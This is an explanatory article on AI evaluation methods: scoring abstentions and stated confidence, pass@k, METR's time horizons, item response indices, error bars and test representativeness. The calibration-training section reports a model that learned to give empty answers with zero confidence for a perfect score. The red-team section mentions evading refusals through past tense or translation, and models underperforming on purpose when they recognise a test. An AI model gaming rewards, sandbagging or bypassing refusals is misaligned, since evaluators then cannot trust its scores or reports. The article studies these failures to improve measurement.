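GPT-5-mini is the better model at every nonzero target shown, but for someone who needs answers that are at least 50% reliable, neither model is good enough to use on questions this hard without another source.

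The scale matters if the evaluator wants to average over targets. With one point for a correct answer and −L for an error, the penalty of 9 dominates the average. Terven and colleagues' scale avoids this. Suppose a system gives the same answer to a question at every target below some level s and abstains above it. Then s works like a stated probability, and the average score on this scale over all targets from 0 to 1 equals half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score.

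It also helps to know whether a system would have been wrong on the questions it declines. Zong and colleagues test this by forcing a best guess after each abstention. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5-mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its correct ones. With the I-CALM prompt, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its correct ones. The simple instruction suits people for whom errors are very harmful, and the I-CALM prompt suits most others.

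If the prompt states a target t, the evaluator should report results for at least two values of t, with the rest of the wording unchanged. Moon also recommends reporting how the grader recognizes an abstention. Many replies in Moon's tests never said they were declining to answer, yet a language-model grader counted them as abstentions. For one model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an explicit statement in the first sentence counted 1%. With a nine-point penalty for errors, reclassifying one abstention as an error cancels out nine correct answers.

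## Can a language model's stated confidence be scored as a probability?

To abstain at the right times, a system needs an estimate of its own chance of being right. Evaluators can get this estimate from a language model in several ways and score it like any other forecast, but they must first decide which event it forecasts.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Event the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
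| Token probabilities | Reads the model's probability for an option letter, or for the words of its answer | The model writes this letter or these words next |
| Stated confidence | Asks for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 | The answer just given is correct |
| P(True) | Shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true and reads the probability of "true" | The proposed answer is correct |
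| Agreement among samples | Asks the question many times and counts how often an answer recurs | Another attempt gives the same answer |

A token's probability is the chance that a model will write that word or piece of a word next. It is close to the chance that an answer is true only if the model tends to write what is likely to be true. In free text, correct answers such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris" also split the probability between them. Models that reason before answering have usually settled on an answer by the time they write it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested one such model that was right 63% of the time, and their figures imply that its answer tokens had an average probability of about 99%.

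Agreement among samples has a different weakness, because a model that makes the same mistake in every sample gets a perfect agreement score. Agreement can still be better calibrated than stated confidence. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares the two on individual claims in biographies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.23 for stated confidence and 0.12 for a measure of how well other samples supported the claim. For GPT-4o, stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for sample support.

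An evaluator can also ask a model for its confidence before it starts a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a model reads the instructions for a computer-terminal task and estimates its chance of success five times. The researchers then score the average estimate against each of several real attempts, treating it as the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

### A wrong answer with a perfect score

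Suppose a model answers a question, states a confidence q that the answer is right, and gets a Brier score for q alone. If the answer has an 80% chance of being right and the model honestly states q = 0.8, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "banana" for the capital of Peru, and stating a confidence of 0.

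The Brier score is still proper, which means that for a given event, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. A flaw detector can't choose which function it has to rate. But when a model rates its own answer, the event is whether that answer is correct, and the model can choose an answer that is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues repair this by adding a point for a correct answer. With an outcome of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the score is

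outcome − (q − outcome)².

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states its confidence as q = p, the average score is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

The repair fails if log loss replaces the Brier score, because the expected score becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

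| Chance of being right, p | Minus the Brier score | One point if correct, minus the Brier score | One point if correct, minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, an honest attempt scores higher than a deliberate error only if its chance of being right, p, is above about 65%. A larger bonus lowers that threshold, but even with five points for a correct answer, the deliberate error still scores higher when p is below about 2%.

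Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus must cover the most that a right answer can lose relative to a wrong one given with the same low confidence, q. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a one-point bonus is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. If the evaluator doesn't allow confidence below 0.1%, a bonus of about 6.9 points is enough.

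Averaged over a test, the repaired score is accuracy minus the Brier score. This equals twice Terven and colleagues' abstention score averaged over all confidence targets. That average represents many users with evenly spread targets, each of whom sees an answer only if its confidence q exceeds their target. Nobody sees an answer with a confidence of 0, so it neither helps nor harms anyone.

The evaluator can also fix the event that the model gives a probability for. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt can ask for a probability for every option. Forecasting benchmarks fix the event in the question, for example by asking whether a bill will pass by June, so an ordinary Brier score is safe to use. Free-text questions have too many possible answers for this approach.

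### Training with the repaired score

Damani and colleagues used the repaired score as a training reward for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the needed paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
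|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Minus Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model in the last row started from the one trained on correctness, then learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score and ECE would have called it perfect.

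Log loss caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, but it did in a toy task where the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next. The version trained with log loss almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34% for the version trained with the Brier score. The exploit was easy to find because the prompt offered the invalid answer as a way to abstain.

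After the model was trained on correctness alone, its stated confidence on HotpotQA had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same model looked well calibrated on another dataset, CommonsenseQA, because its stated confidence was 85% to 100% on nearly every question and about 90% of its answers happened to be right.

Even after training with the repaired score, the model's stated confidences weren't consistent probabilities. When it gave several different answers to one question from an unfamiliar dataset, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1, though at most one answer could be right. The experiments also used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gain on HotpotQA was smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

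### Measurements on frontier models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) made calibration a routine part of reporting on leading models. The prompt requires an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam uses 2,500 questions, and the model o3-mini compares each answer with the reference. The evaluators then calculate a calibration error like ECE, but they square the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and then take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps.

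When the exam first appeared, models typically had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. By late 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The next two had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points.

Part of the long-term fall in calibration error may come from higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge. If a model always states 95% confidence, its error drops from 90 to 45 percentage points when its accuracy rises from 5% to 50%. The Center for AI Safety counts miscalibration on this exam as one of six tests in its Risk Index, which its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* presents as a ranking of models by safety. A model could therefore score as safer on that test just by getting more answers right.

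The exam probably also exaggerates how overconfident models are in everyday use. Contributors could submit a question with an exact answer only if several leading models of the time got it wrong, which favours questions that models answer confidently but incorrectly.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from famous books and facts that the model could hardly know. The prompt asked for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and the main metric was the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

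Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence wasn't universal. On the supposedly unknowable questions, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, the better models usually gave their confidence as 25% but were right far more often than that. The answer options may have contained clues.

Neither test protects against the own-answer trap, and scoring confidence alone already hides differences in accuracy between models. On ConfidenceBench, a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. But Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer got 70.5%, so Gemini's repaired score is 0.72 and the volunteer's is 0.60.

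The trap has a larger effect in Wang and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam with prompts that stated a high penalty for errors. GPT-5-nano had the best (lowest) Brier score of ten models, 0.332, against 0.485 for Gemini 3 Flash. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence and ECE imply accuracies of about 3% for GPT-5-nano and 39% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5-nano scored well because it was nearly always wrong and stated only moderate confidence. The repaired scores are about −0.3 for GPT-5-nano and −0.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. Both are below zero, so a group of users with evenly spread targets would have done better with no answers.

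### Prompts, graders and answer keys

A stated probability depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. With an ordinary request for confidence, the Brier score was 0.218 and the ECE was 0.172. With the I-CALM prompt, which adds payoffs and principles about honesty, the Brier score was 0.186 and the ECE was 0.104. The prompt can change the answers as well as the confidence, so these figures describe the model and prompt together. Stated confidence did behave as a probability should in one respect, since it hardly moved when Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for errors.

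Faulty questions and reference answers can also distort a calibration score. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the questions and reference answers of Humanity's Last Exam and corrected many of them. On the text-only items where the question or answer was changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Across all text-only items, its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. All seven models with published calibration errors improved, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from faulty items. The corrections may favour the models somewhat, because the search for faults relied partly on comparing models' answers with the key, which is better at finding errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them.

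Automatic graders also make mistakes. If a grader's only error is to reject a tenth of correct answers, the answers a perfectly calibrated model gives with 90% confidence will appear to be right only 81% of the time. The same applies to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), where models state their confidence in a proof and the outcome is whether a verifier accepts the proof.

Moon used small open models to measure how much the choice of grader can matter. A language-model grader agreed with human-checked labels on 97% of replies, and a string-matching grader agreed on 84%. On four checkpoints, Moon compared the models' own abstentions with a policy that skipped the same number of questions, choosing those with the lowest P(True). The models withheld more correct answers than the policy did, by about 10 per 100 abstentions with the language-model grader and about 30 with the string-matching grader.

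### Recalibration on other questions

An evaluator with labelled answers can recalibrate a model's confidence, but this assumes that answers the model rates at 95%, for example, will be correct just as often on the next set of questions.

Moon tested whether a correction to P(True) fitted to one set of questions works on another. When a correction fitted to TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, was applied to PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, 29% of answers met a confidence target of 0.75. Fewer than 75% of those answers were right, so abstaining every time would have scored better. A correction fitted to PopQA gave probabilities that were too low on TriviaQA, which did less harm. A correction fitted to easy questions is therefore riskier to reuse than one fitted to hard questions.

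Methods that use a model's internals also become less calibrated on new datasets. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), probes were almost perfectly calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. But when Damani and colleagues tested a probe trained on HotpotQA on the six other datasets, its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.38. Even the ECE of the model trained with the repaired score rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

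Recalibration can still be worthwhile, and it may not need many labels. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, Moon scored a filter based on P(True) on 1,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, with a three-point penalty for errors. Without correction, the filter lost 0.89 points per question. A correction fitted to 100 labelled TriviaQA questions reduced the loss to 0.04, and one fitted to 200 produced a gain of 0.02. Using all 2,540 labelled questions raised the gain only to 0.04, so an evaluator with a limited budget should probably label a few hundred examples from the work the system will do.

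## How should many tasks and repeated attempts be combined into one number?

When a system attempts each task several times, the obvious summary is its average success rate, but systems with the same average can differ greatly in their best results and their reliability.

### Best of several attempts, or all of them

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

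pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The evaluator works these out for each task and then averages over the tasks. The order matters, as three hypothetical systems with the same mean show:

| Success rate per attempt | Mean | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every task | 0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0.6 on the other half | 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.54 |
| 1 on four fifths of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

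Raising the mean to the fifth power gives 0.33 for all three systems, but this is correct only for the first. The third system's score equals its mean whether just one of the attempts has to succeed or all of them do.

Pass@k describes what a system can do at its best. It suits situations where someone can recognise a success and failed attempts matter little, as when a programmer has automatic tests for the code, or an attacker can keep trying an exploit until it works. Pass^k describes how dependable the system is, which matters more for software that handles the same request thousands of times with nobody checking. In both cases k should be close to the number of attempts people will actually make, which is 1 for an attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm.

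Real systems often resemble a mixture of the rows. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help with only some of its failures. The gap between best and dependable performance was wider for Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that were expected to take people more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

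When each task has only a few runs, an evaluator should estimate pass^k and pass@k by counting groups of k runs rather than by putting the observed success rate into the formulas. Suppose a system succeeds in four of six runs, which form 15 pairs. Both runs succeed in six of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.40. At least one succeeds in 14, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.93. Squaring 4/6 to estimate pass^2 gives 0.44, which is too high on average because overestimates of the success rate raise its square more than equal underestimates lower it. A perfect record over six runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a system with a 90% success rate will succeed in all six 53% of the time.

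### When every step must succeed

The arithmetic of pass^k also applies inside a single task if the task has several steps and one mistake ruins the result. For independent steps that are equally hard:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Number of steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 69 |
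| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 693 |

If a test used only 100-step tasks and gave no credit for partial work, scores would be near zero at the first two levels and then rise steeply. The accuracy of each step would have been improving all along, but someone who saw only these scores could easily conclude that a new ability had suddenly appeared.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look abrupt. Other researchers had reported abilities that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. In arithmetic tests of GPT-3 models, improvement looked abrupt when the whole answer had to be exactly right, but mostly smooth when the score counted how many symbols were wrong.

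Grading does not fully explain some sudden jumps in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models scored no better than chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that models make more mistakes once the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes. Estimating success on a long task by compounding the accuracy of its first few steps will therefore give too high a figure.

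All-or-nothing grading is still appropriate when partial work is worthless, as a half-finished database migration may be, because the user needs to know how often the system finishes. Someone forecasting the next model's performance also needs the accuracy per step, which can improve for a long time while the success rate on whole tasks stays close to zero.

### METR's time horizon

The last column of the table expresses ability as a length of task, measured in steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a similar measure that uses human working time instead. A system's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the fitted model predicts success half the time. The human time represents the task's difficulty, not how long the AI system takes, which is usually much less.

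METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid times and uses an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI system then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

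probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks belong to a family, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so that a large family doesn't dominate. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success level p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

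With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. These horizons are close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A slope of 1 would give an 80% horizon of three hours. If success depended only on getting through a series of equally risky steps, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours, about a third of the 50% horizon. The tenfold drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon probably reflects how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

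The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is about 20 seconds in this example. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI did the same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got horizons of about an hour at 50%, 15 minutes at 80% and under a minute at 99%. Such figures are extrapolations. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks per length range. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could reach 99% at any length, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

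### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

In March 2026, METR published a sensitivity analysis of its own measure. The suite had about 230 tasks, the shortest taking a human one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its confidence intervals account for that choice and often extend a factor of two in each direction, but they don't cover the other choices discussed below.

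| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Fit another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher for recent models |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, plausibly 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, plausibly 0% to 50% |
| Drop the tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, within about 10% for most others | Lower for most recent models |

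The curve makes the horizons sensitive to failures on easy tasks. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and METR chooses h and β by, in effect, minimising log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

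This is a serious fault in a headline measure, because a system can improve and get a lower score. A simple repair is to give all systems the same slope. METR found that this version also best predicted results on left-out task families. Nguyen and Fithian likewise reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures based on proper scoring rules.

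They also dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from two to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Estimates of the 80% horizon have been even less settled. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimates an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty but under one minute for a randomly chosen task, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his version of such a model also averaged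 over hard and easy tasks, but gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had treated errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty, and its author agreed that this could explain the gap.

The estimated rate of progress is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts counted as evidence about a task's length. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, all the horizons halve but the doubling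 time stays the same. Such an error would distort the trend only if it grew or shrank with task length, for example because METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

### When systems outgrow the tasks

A time horizon near or beyond the length of the longest tasks depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR first responded to this problem by adding tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6's interval then ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper limit was more than twice the length of any task in the suite. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements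 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR changed what it reported for the next models. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not set one. It reported instead that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, had solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and still sometimes misread detailed instructions. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at work that a computer can check. It based this judgment mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic, the developer.

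These verdicts are less tidy than a number of hours, but better than a precise estimate that the tasks can't support. An evaluator can still report a lower limit, meaning the longest range of tasks on which the system clearly exceeds 50%, and say that the upper limit is unknown.

METR published an update on time horizons on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Longer tasks make such figures possible, but they are the hardest to time because few people can be hired to spend a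 week on a test.

### Item response models and composite indices

The time horizon is a special case of an *item response model*, a method that educational testers developed for comparing students who sat different exams. The usual version gives each system an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

An item with a high discrimination parameter *a* sharply separates systems whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below. METR's original model bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans. An ordinary item response model estimates difficulty from the systems' results alone, which makes it possible to compare systems that have never taken the same test.

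Suppose model P scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. Model Q has taken only the easy benchmark and model R only the hard one, and each scored 73%. With a = 1 throughout, ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds of success, which are about 2 for 88%, 1 for 73% and 0 for 50%. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder than the easy one, Q is one unit below P, and R is one unit above P. Under these estimates, R would score about 95% on the easy benchmark and Q about 27% on the hard one. A plain average of available scores would have ranked Q and R equal.

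The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach to place many models on one scale, treating whole benchmarks as items. Nguyen and Fithian point out that giving up an outside anchor such as human time lets Epoch combine many kinds of benchmark but makes the index harder to interpret. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, so it makes no sense to call one model "20% more capable" than another.

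Ratios between rates of progress are more meaningful, because they stay the same when the zero or the unit changes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, that the company's models have advanced about twice as fast on this index since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This ratio still depends on the assumed S-shaped relation between ability and score. A differently shaped curve could fit the rankings equally well but stretch one part of the scale, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration.

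A single ability score also assumes that a model which is better at one thing tends to be better at others. That is a fair approximation for tracking general progress, but a buyer who needs a system for tax law has no reason to let chess or biology affect the ranking. People choose the weights in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, whereas in an item response model, benchmarks count for more if they separate the tested models well, whether or not anyone cares about their content. The benchmark items may also not resemble the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of employees.

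### Error bars

Any summary score needs an error bar if people will apply it beyond the tasks in the test. For a success rate p on n independent items with one attempt each, the *standard error* is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a system solves 80 of 100 items, its success rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%.

Six attempts at each of 100 tasks usually give a less precise score than one attempt at each of 600 tasks. Take the system that always solves half of its tasks and solves the other half 60% of the time. On 100 tasks drawn at random, the standard error of its score is 4 points with one attempt per task and 2.4 points with six. Treating the 600 attempts as independent would wrongly give 1.6 points. More attempts can't bring the true standard error below 2 points, because part of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were drawn. After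 a handful of attempts per task, a limited budget is usually better spent on new tasks.

Related items also increase the standard error. Suppose the 100 items come in 20 groups of five, such as five questions about one document, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3, and the standard error rises from 4 points to about 7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that accounting for such groups more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests. METR accounts for them by randomly resampling task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve. It repeats this many times and uses the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

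Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one, provided they take the same test. Suppose one solves 80 of 100 items and the other solves 70. If they had taken separate tests, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 22 points, so the lead could be luck. On a shared test, the evaluator can look at the items that only one model solved. If the first model alone solved 12 and the second alone solved two, the interval narrows to about 3 to 17 points. Items that both solved or both failed show how hard the test was, but not which model is better.

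The same idea applies to time horizons. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the tasks, fits both models to each resample and records the ratio of their horizons. The models' separate intervals can overlap even when one model has the longer horizon in nearly every resample. The gain for METR's data is limited, though. The METR author who wrote about 99% horizons calls the error bars on comparisons only "a bit smaller", and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

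## How well do test items represent the work a system will do?

Error bars reflect chance in the choice of items, but not differences between the test and the work the system will do, which can matter much more.

The *target population* of an evaluation is the set of tasks, users and conditions that its claim covers. "This system resolves 80% of support emails" is a claim about a certain company's emails, in a certain period, with certain tools. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, define how well a system does in deployment as an average over the situations it will meet. For a few types of task, this is

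success rate in use = sum over types of (share of the work × success rate on that type).

Suppose that 90% of a company's support emails are routine and 10% are disputes, but a test has equal numbers of each.

| | Routine emails | Disputes | Test score | Success on the company's emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| System Q | 85% | 70% | 77.5% | 83.5% |

Q wins the test, but P is better for the company. A bigger test with the same mix would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong choice. (An evaluator who knows the real shares can reweight the results.)

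To learn what share of the work each kind of task makes up, or to draw items at random, the evaluator needs a list of real tasks, such as last year's emails. Few benchmarks start from such a list. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), designers typically pick items that span a range of difficulty, have a clear answer and are easy to verify. METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

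Each of these preferences is reasonable, but together they mean that the score alone doesn't show whether the system would do better or worse in real work. Hard items lower the score, while clear and checkable ones tend to raise it. Developers also train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so models may be unusually good at them.

### How a test can differ from the work

The support emails can illustrate six kinds of mismatch:

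| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong topics | The test is about refunds, but most customers write about deliveries |
| Wrong difficulty | Half of the test emails are disputes, compared with a tenth of the real ones |
| Missing context | The test leaves out the customer's earlier messages |
| Cleaner conditions | Every test email makes one clear request, and the order database always works |
| Leaked items | The test emails and good replies to them were in the model's training data |
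| Different success criteria | The grader checks whether the reply cites the right policy, but the customer wants a parcel |

Results can vary greatly with the type of task. METR's time horizons come mostly from software and research tasks. When METR applied the same method to computer tasks that depend on vision, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Missing context can make a test harder, because the system lacks information it could have used, or easier, because it doesn't have to search for that information. METR designs self-contained tasks and times people who are new to them, so a "two-hour task" would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project would probably be faster. METR also found that AI agents (systems that act through tools) did worse on messier tasks. Most jobs are messier than METR's tests because they involve other people and results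 that no program can grade.

Qi and colleagues rated what seven well-known benchmarks cover, including SWE-bench for software repair and WebArena for web tasks. None meaningfully covered social context, and only two even partly covered how serious the consequences of a failure would be. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but a test that penalises every failure equally can't show whether a system is more careful when the stakes are higher.

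### Harmful prompts and ordinary chat

Developers often test safety with lists of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) compared two public lists, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words the texts share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning.

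| Average similarity | By shared words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Kaur concludes only that the lists don't represent ordinary use. A list could differ greatly from ordinary chat and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether the lists do.

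The gap is unsurprising, since requests for harmful help will resemble each other more than they resemble requests for recipes. Kaur also found that, on two measures of the distance between whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the chat queries. This result may be more informative, because it means the two can't both be very close to what attackers send.

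If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.57% on prompts drawn independently from the same source. The result sets no limit on the failure rate for prompts from another source unless the evaluator can justify an assumption about how the two sources are related. For example, attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense or translating it. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and may deliberately underperform.

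### Automatic grading and review by maintainers

*SWE-bench Verified* is one of the best-known tests of programming ability. According to Epoch AI's page on it, its 500 items come from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The system writes a patch, and a program tests it. In a real project, a maintainer would also have to accept the patch and merge it into the code.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models, covering 95 items. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches were AI-written.

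The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human patches. The published rates imply that they would have merged a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the automatic tests. Across all items, the models' average merge rate was 35 percentage points below their average test score.

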